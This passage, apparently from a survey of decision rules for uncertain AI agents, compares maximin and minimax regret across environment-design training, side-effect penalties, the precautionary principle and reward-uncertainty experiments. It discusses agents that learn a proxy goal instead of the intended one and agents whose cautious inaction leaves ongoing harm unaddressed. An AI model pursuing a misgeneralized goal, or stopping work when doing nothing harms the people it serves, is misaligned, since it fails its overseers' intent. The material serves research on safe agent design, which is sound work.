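Rejecting dominated options broke the tie in the shared-disaster case, but it doesn't help here. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in these problems no rule dominates any other, even a strange one. They suggest picking the optimal rule that randomises least often, which in the example is the straight-line rule. They note that the tie is harmless if minimax regret captures everything the policy maker cares about, though it may make the recommendation harder to explain.

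### Training that stalls

Ties between regrets can also stop an agent from learning. In *unsupervised environment design*, a training method for reinforcement learning, an adversary picks the environments, or *levels*, where the agent practises. In the most common version, the adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest. If training reaches a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent's policy minimises the largest regret.

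*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how this goes wrong. In its example, some levels are T-shaped mazes where the agent must turn left or right without seeing where the goal is. It gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it, so guessing earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes that the agent can learn to solve, for a reward of at most 0.9.

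| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right | Ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, and solve ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess, and fail ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Minimax regret ranks these policies equally. No policy can avoid the regret of guessing in the T-mazes, so differences between policies on the ordinary mazes don't affect the ranking, just as the leak made the differences between plans irrelevant under maximin. An ideal adversary keeps choosing the two T-mazes, each half the time, and the agent gets no practice on the other mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

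They propose a refinement called *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, which works as follows:

1. Find a policy that minimises the largest regret, together with the levels the adversary picks against it.
2. Fix what the policy does in every history of observations and actions that could occur in those levels.
3. Remove those levels, and minimise the largest regret on the rest by changing only what the policy does in other histories.
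4. Repeat until the adversary has picked every level.

In symbols, let π be the current policy and Θ′ the levels picked so far. After a history τ, the new policy π′ chooses action a with probability

π′(a | τ) = π(a | τ) if τ can occur when following π in a level in Θ′

and it is free to choose differently after any other history. In the example, the agent goes on guessing in the T-mazes and then learns to solve the ordinary ones.

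Beukman and colleagues prove that each round of refinement keeps the overall limit on regret, leaves regret on earlier levels unchanged, and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. The refinement may still miss improvements, because a remaining level can look exactly like an earlier one for a while, and the agent must then act as it did before.

The ReMiDi algorithm trains an agent against a series of adversaries. Each adversary has to avoid levels that the agent couldn't distinguish from those already used. In practice, it trains against each adversary for a fixed time and stops after a few rounds, without waiting until every level has come up.

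One of their experiments uses a game with 64 levers, where the one correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The agent can see which lever is correct in some levels, but not in the hidden levels, where the rewards are ten times larger. Guessing in a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, compared with 2 for pulling a wrong lever in a visible level. Under standard regret-based training, the agent therefore practised almost entirely on hidden levels and failed even when it could see the answer. An agent trained with ReMiDi did equally well on the hidden levels, succeeding about 1 time in 64, and got every visible level right.

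They also trained four simulated robots to walk. In some levels, the robot instead had to take an arbitrary action, without being able to observe which one, for a large reward or penalty. The table gives average scores on ordinary walking over ten runs.

| Robot | Training on highest regret | Training on lowest return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
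| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Maximin training, which uses the levels with the lowest return, failed in much the same way as training on regret. But Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove, and they say such regret hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories each level can produce, and its guarantees hold only if training reaches an equilibrium.

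In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually led to the same behaviour as the right one in training. They prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible also performs within ε of the best possible result wherever it is deployed, provided the agent can see which level it is in. If it can't, the shortfall can grow to ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret in the worst mixture of levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment.

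In the maze example, the unavoidable regret is 1 in the T-mazes and 0 in the ordinary ones, so g is 1 even for an agent deployed only in ordinary mazes. That agent can earn at most 0.9, so the guarantee is worthless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' can address this.

Other researchers have changed how the adversary scores levels. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best policy for every level, which *No Regrets* (2024) calls intractable in complex settings, so existing methods estimate regret. Beukman and colleagues think these imperfect estimates are one reason stagnation has been rare, and they expect stagnation to matter more as the estimates improve. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) continues the work on better estimates and keeps minimax regret as the goal.

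In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) discuss scoring levels by *learnability* instead of regret. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), so levels that the agent always or never solves score zero. They extend the score to tasks with outcomes other than pass or fail, and their method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments. They give a training algorithm that provably converges to a local solution when the score is regret, but leave the theory for learnability to future work.

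Learnability would give the hidden levers a low score, because the agent almost never guesses right. But it would give the T-mazes the highest possible score, because an agent that guesses there succeeds half the time, even though it has nothing left to learn.

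## Whether doing nothing is safe

When doing nothing scores zero under every candidate reward function, maximin selects it whenever every other option scores below zero under at least one of them. Minimax regret occasionally selects it too. How safe this is depends on what happens afterwards, which depends on what the designer meant by doing nothing.

### Four things that doing nothing can mean

Suppose software takes over a crane from its human operator and lifts a steel beam off a lorry. When the beam is hanging over a road, the software becomes unsure what the site manager wants, and it does nothing.

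| Meaning of doing nothing | What happens to the beam |
|---|---|
| Send no commands | The winch keeps turning at its last speed and pulls the beam into the top of the crane |
| Shut down | The brakes lock, and the beam hangs over the road until someone comes |
| Stay in the initial state | The software has to lower the beam back onto the lorry |
| No agent on the site | The operator would have put the beam in place by now |

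Returning to the initial state takes a long series of precise movements, so it isn't really inaction. The agent also can't choose a world without an agent. If that world is assigned a value of zero, shutting down can score below zero like any other option, so it loses its built-in advantage under maximin.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that an empty action has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. That assumption fails on this crane, because only cutting the power locks the brakes. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses as its baseline a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this differs from a world with an idle agent, because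 an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings. For instance, the crane's operator may have gone home because the agent was there.

These researchers want agents to avoid unnecessary side effects. Their methods subtract a penalty from the task reward for moving the world away from a baseline:

total reward = task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

Here d is the distance between the two states and β is the weight of the penalty. The agent's incentives depend on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized once the customer has eaten the sushi, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

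A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start avoids this, because the customer eats the sushi in that baseline too. But suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Once it has collected its reward, it has a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removes this reason, since the agent is penalized for each change only once. It can also remove the reason to prevent damage that the agent has set in motion. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the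 penalty.

To count delayed effects, this method also has to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that a self-driving car entering a bend would crash. Lindner and colleagues say that inaction is often safe for something like a cleaning robot but can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control. Measuring from the start doesn't always help, because a car may already be moving when the agent takes over from a human driver. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

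### What setting the null action to zero can hide

In the shared drive example, doing nothing was no worse than the other options under r3 because the leak was already over. Suppose r3 is replaced with r4, under which the owner still cares only about confidentiality but the leak is ongoing. Many duplicates and old drafts contain customers' bank details, and anyone with an old link can open them. Plan A deletes nearly all of these files, plan B deletes only the duplicates, and doing nothing leaves all of them exposed.

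| | r1: tidiness | r2: a full record | r4: a continuing leak | Lowest value | Lowest gain over doing nothing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −60 | −60 | 0 | 50 |
| Plan A | 10 | −4 | −10 | −10 | −4 | 4 |
| Plan B | 4 | −1 | −20 | −20 | −1 | 10 |

Maximin picks plan A on the raw values, but it picks doing nothing once the null action's value is subtracted to make that action worth zero under every hypothesis. Under r4, the subtraction adds 60 to every value. Doing nothing, which was the worst outcome in the table, becomes zero, and the two plans become gains of 50 and 40. Maximin still rejects plan B because it loses one point under r2. The agent would do nothing even if the leak were a thousand times worse, because the subtraction would still set the value of doing nothing to zero.

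Minimax regret picks plan A, since doing nothing is 50 points worse than plan A under r4.

*Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI* describes the aim of building an AI that is not bad for any possible utility function. Doing nothing is very bad under r4, and it looks neutral only because of where the zero point of r4's scale is set.

Keeping the raw values doesn't make maximin cautious either. Suppose the agent could also wipe the entire drive, which would be worth −9 under r1, −9 under r2 and −5 under r4. Wiping the drive is worse than doing nothing under both r1 and r2. Raw maximin picks it anyway, because its lowest value is one point higher than plan A's. Minimax regret still picks plan A, whose largest regret is now 5, compared with 19 for wiping the drive.

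Raw maximin can therefore lead to drastic action when doing nothing has the largest worst-case loss. If the only options were doing nothing and one drastic plan, the agent would accept a loss of 59 points under r1 to avoid a loss of 60 under r4.

### Where harm begins

A designer also needs a way to tell whether an agent has done harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues reject the two usual standards, the best and worst performance that any policy could achieve.

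A plan can fall short of the best case without doing harm. Under r1, plan B has a regret of 6 but leaves the owner 4 points better off than doing nothing. Under r2, plan A has a regret of 4 but leaves the owner 4 points worse off than doing nothing.

The worst case is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about. But the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it will cause a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people who cut down a rainforest without intending to harm the animals in it. The result is catastrophic for the animals, but deliberate torture would be much worse.

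They therefore propose two other reference values. The first is the *baseline value*, the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is detrimental, but that includes a robot knocking over a vase, so they need a second value to measure how bad the harm is.

*Orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the states follow the probability distribution with the shortest possible description as a computer program, and they are independent of the true reward function. Write V∅ for baseline value and V⊥ for orthogonal value. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

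V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

This covers any performance at or below the baseline if η is 0, but only performance at or below orthogonal value if η is 1. At orthogonal value, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid where the reward is highest near one square and lowest near another. People have already brought the state close to the high-reward square and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with an expected value of 3.9 would undo half of the benefit, and its performance would be 0.5-catastrophic.

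Their other example is Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. A designer wants a city but is so afraid of spiders that a city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be worse than no city. Filling the world with random blocks takes a 12-symbol program, not counting the standard opening and closing code. The result would almost certainly contain neither the desired city nor the spider city. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program that short could describe either one. Orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case.

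The baseline shows whether the agent made things worse, but not whether doing nothing was acceptable. If the owner's true reward function is r4, the baseline is −60, so an agent that does nothing and stays at −60 has done no harm by this definition. In Marklund and colleagues' examples, people are steadily improving the world, so not interfering is a good standard. It is a weaker standard when things are getting worse and the agent could help.

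Both reference values are also averages over the designer's uncertainty, so a design can beat the baseline on average and still do badly under one reward hypothesis. A maximin agent would try to avoid that outcome. Marklund and colleagues also mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human. On the building site, the agent would be compared with the operator's own work with the crane, provided the operator is still there.

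### Whether precaution forbids everything

Regulators face a similar problem with the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticises a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version forbids every course of action, including inaction, because each carries some risk of that kind.

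Strict testing of new drugs, for example, protects patients from dangerous ones but makes others wait for drugs that would help them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more fossil fuel. Sunstein discusses a proposal to lower the US limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. It might save more than a hundred lives a year or as few as five, and would cost over $200 million a year. The cost might push people towards private wells with more arsenic in them. Some researchers also think that expensive regulation causes deaths, perhaps as many as thirty for $200 million.

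Each option here risks a disaster that another might avoid, so a rule that rejects every option with a possible disaster rejects them all. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because of loss aversion. They feel a loss from the status quo more strongly than a missed benefit. In effect, they give the status quo a value of zero, so the rule seems to recommend leaving things as they are.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that regulating and not regulating usually carry unequal possible harms. But the problem returns if both choices carry a severe danger. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel makes the same objection to requiring a minimum level of evidence, since the harms of a precaution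 may meet that standard too.

Stephen Gardiner's reply is to restrict maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls:

- Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the outcomes are.
- The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
- The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

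The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable. On the original shared drive, every option is worth −100 under r3, so no acceptable minimum exists. Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't apply, which avoids the tie but leaves the agent without advice. Steel objects that several other rules agree with maximin in the easy cases that meet Gardiner's conditions, so those cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution at all, and draws instead on a range of practices in navigation.

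Steel's own version first requires that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. A precaution must also be *consistent*, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, people should prefer the less costly ones. Steel calls this requirement *efficiency*.

In the drive with r4, a rule against any option that could be worth −50 or less excludes only doing nothing, so it can consistently recommend either plan. A rule against any option that could be worth −5 or less excludes all three, so it can't justify any of them. A well-chosen limit therefore answers Sunstein when the dangers are unequal. No limit helps in the original drive, where every option could be worth −100, because it would exclude either all of them or none. A designer could avoid this by counting only the harm that an option causes,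 but that requires a baseline again.

Another defence of doing nothing is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that regulation is itself an action, so a government would be responsible for the harm its regulations cause. The defence seems stronger for an AI system that nobody has put in charge of anything. It doesn't apply to the crane's software, because the software itself lifted the beam over the road.

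Defenders also disagree about which decision rule is the precautionary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake that might be saved by adding iron acetate. The treatment would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, while the death of the lake counts as −12.

| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Lowest value | Largest regret |
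|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, while minimax regret favors treating the lake. Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary rule, because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The maximin choice depends on the scenario in which nothing can save the lake, so it gives up the chance of saving the lake if treatment works.

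In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) proves that one version of the principle conflicts with a reasonable requirement, that an option gets better if a bad outcome becomes less likely and nothing else changes. This version rejects whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and rules out neither if the risk is equal. Suppose two plans carry the same risk of catastrophe, but one is more likely to go well otherwise. The principle allows both plans, while the requirement allows only the better one. Maximin similarly treats options as equal when they share the same worst case.

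The result builds on earlier work by Martin Peterson, and Stewart extends it to cases where people can't compare some probabilities or some values. The result still requires some comparisons of probability, and a bare admitted set provides almost none. Defenders could also drop the part about equally likely catastrophes, though Stewart proves a similar conflict for a version without it.

### What it costs to do nothing

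The argument that people can resume a delayed task but can't restore deleted files depends on somebody resuming the task. If clutter lowers the owner's reward by 0.2 points a week under r1, a 20-week delay loses 4 points, as much as plan A could lose under r2. Losses from a continuing leak could build up much faster.

Doing nothing can also prevent people from finding out whether a change would be good. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski sees this as a cost of institutions that favour the status quo, to be weighed against the possible benefits. One remedy he studies is *adaptive diversification*, giving different people different treatments and adjusting the share who receive each one as evidence comes in. He examines how far this can work when a society decides by voting or by negotiation between two parties.

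The agent on the shared drive could likewise try plan A on 5% of the folders and then ask the owner to review the result. If the loss is proportional, the trial scores −0.2 under r2, so maximin still ranks it below the null action, which scores zero. The agent would also need the owner's response to learn which reward hypothesis is true, because the state of the folders can't show that.

A third risk is what designers may do when their agent refuses to act. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with penalties for side effects. In an environment where even small actions have large, unpredictable effects, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting, while a weak one may let it cause harm. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts its effects in more detail, because it can foresee more of the changes. The penalty has to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

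A designer with an admitted set can make the agent act by removing hypotheses from the set. On the drive with r4, removing r2 is enough. With the null action at zero, plan A then gains at least 10 and plan B at least 4, so the agent carries out plan A. But r2 was the only hypothesis under which plan A was worse than doing nothing. If the owner does want a full record, the designer has removed the hypothesis that would have protected that record. The danger is greatest when the designer removes a hypothesis only because it stops the agent, without any evidence that it is false.

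### When doing nothing is a safety feature

Doing nothing is a safety feature when the agent can really do it and when, under every admitted hypothesis, it is nearly as good for the owner as the best available alternative. A designer can check the second condition by computing the null action's regret under each hypothesis. On the original drive, its regret under r3 was zero, because stopping made the leak no worse. Under r4 its regret is 50, so stopping is a failure even though maximin selects it when the null action is scored at zero. The weakness of this check, as with regret generally, is that it depends on the unit chosen for each hypothesis.

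A pause is safer if someone notices it and can take over before the delay does more harm. Stopping is also easier to justify if the alternatives could do permanent damage. An agent that stops before deleting old drafts, and whose owner looks into it the same day, meets both conditions. If nobody is watching, the same pause may last indefinitely.

Doing nothing fails when the agent is in the middle of a task that needs constant control, or when things are getting worse and the agent could help. It also fails in the long run if the agent stops so often that its designers remove the hypotheses that made it cautious.

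For tasks that are dangerous to abandon, the designer can prepare a safe way to stop, such as lowering the beam to the ground or pulling the car over. Lindner and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to design a default policy known to be safe, but warn that this can take a long time and isn't always possible. With this policy as the reference point, a car using maximin pulls over when its hypotheses disagree, even if under one of them it should keep driving to the hospital.

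## What experiments with uncertain agents found

Several research groups have built agents that plan or train by maximin or minimax regret and compared the results. In some experiments the agent is unsure of its rewards, like an agent with an admitted set. In others it knows its reward function but is unsure of its environment, such as where the walls of a maze are. Results about uncertain environments apply only partly to reward hypotheses, because a single reward function has a common zero and unit, which a set of reward hypotheses lacks.

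### Planning with bounds on the rewards

Regan and Boutilier tested a planner on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. They gave the planner the effects of its actions but only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The planner asked a simulated user yes-or-no questions, which the user answered truthfully from a hidden reward function, and computed a new policy after each answer.

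Some planners used maximin and others used minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier also tried two ways of choosing questions. One always asks about the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. The other weights each gap by how often the planner's current policy would collect that reward, so it skips rewards that hardly affect the decision. (Under minimax regret, it also considers the rival policy that makes the current one look worst.)

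The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the best policy for the hidden reward function, by what Regan and Boutilier call a "wide margin". With weighted questions, the regret planner found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average. After fewer than 100, it could prove that its policy was optimal. Most of the rewards were still very uncertain at that point, and the total width of the bounds was 67.8% of its starting value. Asking about the reward with the widest gap between its bounds cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

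After the earliest stages, this planner also beat the maximin planners on guaranteed value, even though that is the quantity maximin maximises. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to its questions, which narrowed the bounds that mattered most.

The maximin planner's weakness is easy to see from the arithmetic. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. Write f(s, a) for that frequency in situation s with action a, and ℓ(s, a) for the lower bound on the reward. Frequencies are never negative, so when each reward has its own separate bounds,

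minᵣ Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a) = Σ f(s, a) · ℓ(s, a)

Every policy has the same worst case, in which all the rewards equal their lower bounds. A maximin planner therefore treats the lower bounds as the true rewards and ignores the upper bounds. When the user answers "no" to "is this reward at least 50?", only an upper bound changes, so the planner keeps its policy.

The random problems contained no shared disaster and no null action, so maximin neither rated the options equally nor recommended doing nothing. It still did worse than minimax regret.

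A second test used a more realistic task, dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 situations and ten actions, giving 900 combinations. The regret planner's loss fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, its questions covered only 12% of the combinations, compared with about 68% for the maximin planner, which chose questions in the same way.

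Real users would be less reliable than the simulated one. Every true reward in the random problems came from the same fixed interval, so nobody had to decide how to compare a point under one hypothesis with a point under another. Minimax regret could be calculated exactly only for small problems, so the server task needed an approximation, whose average error in tests on random problems was well under 10%.

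*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) studies planning when both the costs and the effects of actions are uncertain, as when a doctor doesn't know how a particular patient will respond. Its method lets an imaginary opponent choose new costs and effects every n steps. If n is 1, the opponent can combine the worst parts of different hypotheses, which exaggerates the regret. A larger n reduces the exaggeration but takes longer to compute. The paper reports that the method considerably outperformed earlier ones on synthetic and real-world problems.

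### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their lava example, in which the robot is unsure of its rewards, on a simulated grid called *Lavaland*. The robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 5% lava.

One robot follows the written reward literally. The other, cautious robot treats it only as evidence and plans for the worst of several sampled sets of weights.

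The experiment had two simple versions, in which the robot could detect each type of terrain directly:

- In one, lava was simply a new type of terrain.
- In the other, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so a literal robot could mistake it for the target.

In two harder versions, the robot had only 50 numbers describing each square instead of a lava detector. The designer either fitted a reward directly to those numbers or first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target.

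Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often each robot entered lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and also avoided it when the designer had fitted the reward to the raw numbers. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which could misclassify a lava square as the target before the robot began to plan.

This measure counts only one kind of mistake, so a robot that never left its starting square would get a perfect score. The test maps also contained no unfamiliar terrain worth visiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a risk-averse robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, because it would avoid the giant pot of gold as well as the lava.

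*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) adds such questions. The agent collects several 12-by-12 grids into a batch, and a person says which of a few candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour in each grid. The agent updates its beliefs and carries them over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, using either the worst sampled reward for each square or the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement. Liampas reports that this method was more efficient and accurate than earlier ones and adapted quickly to unfamiliar features. But it showed some "blindness to success", a tendency of risk-averse methods to overlook good outcomes.

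### Which reference point worked best

Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested several planning methods on the two simple versions of Lavaland. They also compared their three reference points: the robot's initial state, its average features in training, and the term based on all the paths it could take.

Using the average training features as the reference point worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it had taken before. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. A robot in a very different place might have no familiar path to follow.

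The reference point based on all paths is closely related to regret. To calculate it, the designer takes the exponential of each path's value, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. With N options, this gives

c(r) = log Σₓ exp r(x)

One term in the sum belongs to the best option, and none of the N terms is larger than that one. Taking logarithms gives

maxₓ r(x) ≤ c(r) ≤ maxₓ r(x) + log N

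The quantity c(r) is therefore a smoothed maximum that exceeds the true maximum by at most log N. Subtracting it from r(a) gives the negative of option a's regret, minus an error between zero and log N. When regrets are large compared with log N, maximising the lowest of these scores is almost the same as minimising the largest regret.

On the original shared drive, where N is 3 and log N is about 1.10, the scores are:

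| | r1: tidiness | r2: a full record | r3: confidentiality | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10.00 | −0.33 | −1.10 | −10.00 |
| Plan A | 0.00 | −4.33 | −1.10 | −4.33 |
| Plan B | −6.00 | −1.33 | −1.10 | −6.00 |

Plan A wins, as it does under minimax regret, and the leak no longer makes the options tie. The lowest scores are close to the negatives of the largest regrets, which are 10, 4 and 6.

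The approximation gets worse when the values are small. If every value on the drive is divided by 10, exact minimax regret still picks plan A, but the smoothed version picks plan B, because the lowest scores become −1.65 for doing nothing, −1.35 for plan A and −1.25 for plan B. The approximation also gets worse with more options. With a million paths, log N is about 13.8, and a disaster shared by all of them gives each a score of −13.8, so any paths that score higher than that under all the other hypotheses tie. A designer can shrink the error by multiplying the rewards by a large number before taking exponentials and dividing the logarithm by the same number afterwards.

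In this comparison, a familiar default did better than something close to regret. One possible reason is that regret also counts the loss from avoiding lava that might have been valuable. The comparison was preliminary and covered only two simple problems, so it is weak evidence against regret in general.

The same trial found that choosing the worst weights separately at each step was substantially more robust than choosing them once for the whole path. This seems odd, because the step-by-step method combines losses from hypotheses that can't all be true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the cause is sampling. The whole-path method needs a single sampled set of weights that is pessimistic about every type of terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain such a set. The extra pessimism of the step-by-step method may have made up for the missing hypotheses.

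### Adversaries that build the training environment

Maximin can also fail during training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. An adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agent saw only a small area around itself. Its reward function was known and fixed, so the agent was uncertain only about the environment.

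An adversary that earns more when the agent earns less can create a shared disaster in every round by walling off the goal. The agent then gets zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues instead reward the adversary for regret, in a method called PAIRED. Regret depends on the best possible score in each maze, which is usually unknown, so they train a second agent, the *antagonist*, and estimate regret as

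best score of the antagonist − average score of the main agent

If the goal is unreachable, the main agent and the antagonist both score zero, so the adversary earns nothing. It earns most from mazes that the antagonist solves and the main agent doesn't. Since the agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the main agent still fails. Once the main agent can solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one.

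The choice of rule matters in a small example with two environments. One policy scores 0 in both, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the policy that always scores 0, which serves as a null action here, and gives up 100 points in the first environment to avoid losing one in the second. That policy's largest regret is 100 and the other's is 1, so minimax regret picks the other policy.

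Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks where the gap between the lowest score for a success and the highest score for a failure is wider than the range of scores within either group. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret picks a policy that does so too. Maximin may not pick such a policy, as the example shows.

They tested the trained agents on mazes designed by a person, with ten attempts by each of five agents per method. The two hardest gave these success rates:

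| Test maze | Random training mazes | Adversary that lowers reward | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

The PAIRED agents did best but still failed most of their attempts. On the easiest tests the methods were much closer together.

In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The limit on the adversary's strength rose over the first 300 rounds of training and was then removed. After that, the adversary trained to lower reward made hopping impossible, and the robot received no reward for the rest of its training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and robots trained with it performed better when mass and friction changed.

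A regret-based adversary still needs a few solvable environments to start from. In a version where the adversary filled in the grid square by square, agents learned to solve only mazes with a shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the adversary's first, random attempts were mostly impossible mazes where neither agent could score, so the adversary had no regret to learn from.

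Abdel Sadek and colleagues used newer training methods and confirmed the problem with maximin. In their experiments, an adversary collected the mazes on which the agent earned least. Usually about 80% of these were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

That study's main subject is closer to uncertainty about rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train a simulated mouse to find cheese that is almost always in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. The researchers call "go to the corner" a *proxy goal*, and they call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there can lose reward. The training reward itself is correct, so only the environment varies between levels.

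Ordinary training maximises average reward, which rare levels hardly affect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training error. If most levels are distinguishing after deployment, this mouse can fail most of the time.

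An adversary that maximises regret can choose distinguishing levels as often as it likes. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in those levels, so it can't be close to the minimax-regret solution. This reasoning underlies the paper's guarantee that a nearly optimal minimax-regret policy stays nearly optimal wherever it is deployed.

They tested the theory on three tasks:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the proxy goal is to reach the corner.
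- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so it may learn to collect more of them than it can use.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained on random levels learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless the share was around 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of training on random levels protected less against learning the wrong goal than 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

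The regret-based methods kept the levels with the highest estimated regret. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best method also made edited copies of its levels and calculated regret exactly. It worked on all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the share was zero, it worked only if its edits could create distinguishing levels.

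Calculating regret exactly required a program that solved each maze, which a designer won't have for most real tasks. A more practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent average score on a level from its highest score there. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests because the agent rarely gets a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so its highest score doesn't measure how much better it could do. The editing method did worse than random training because the adversary was selecting the wrong levels.

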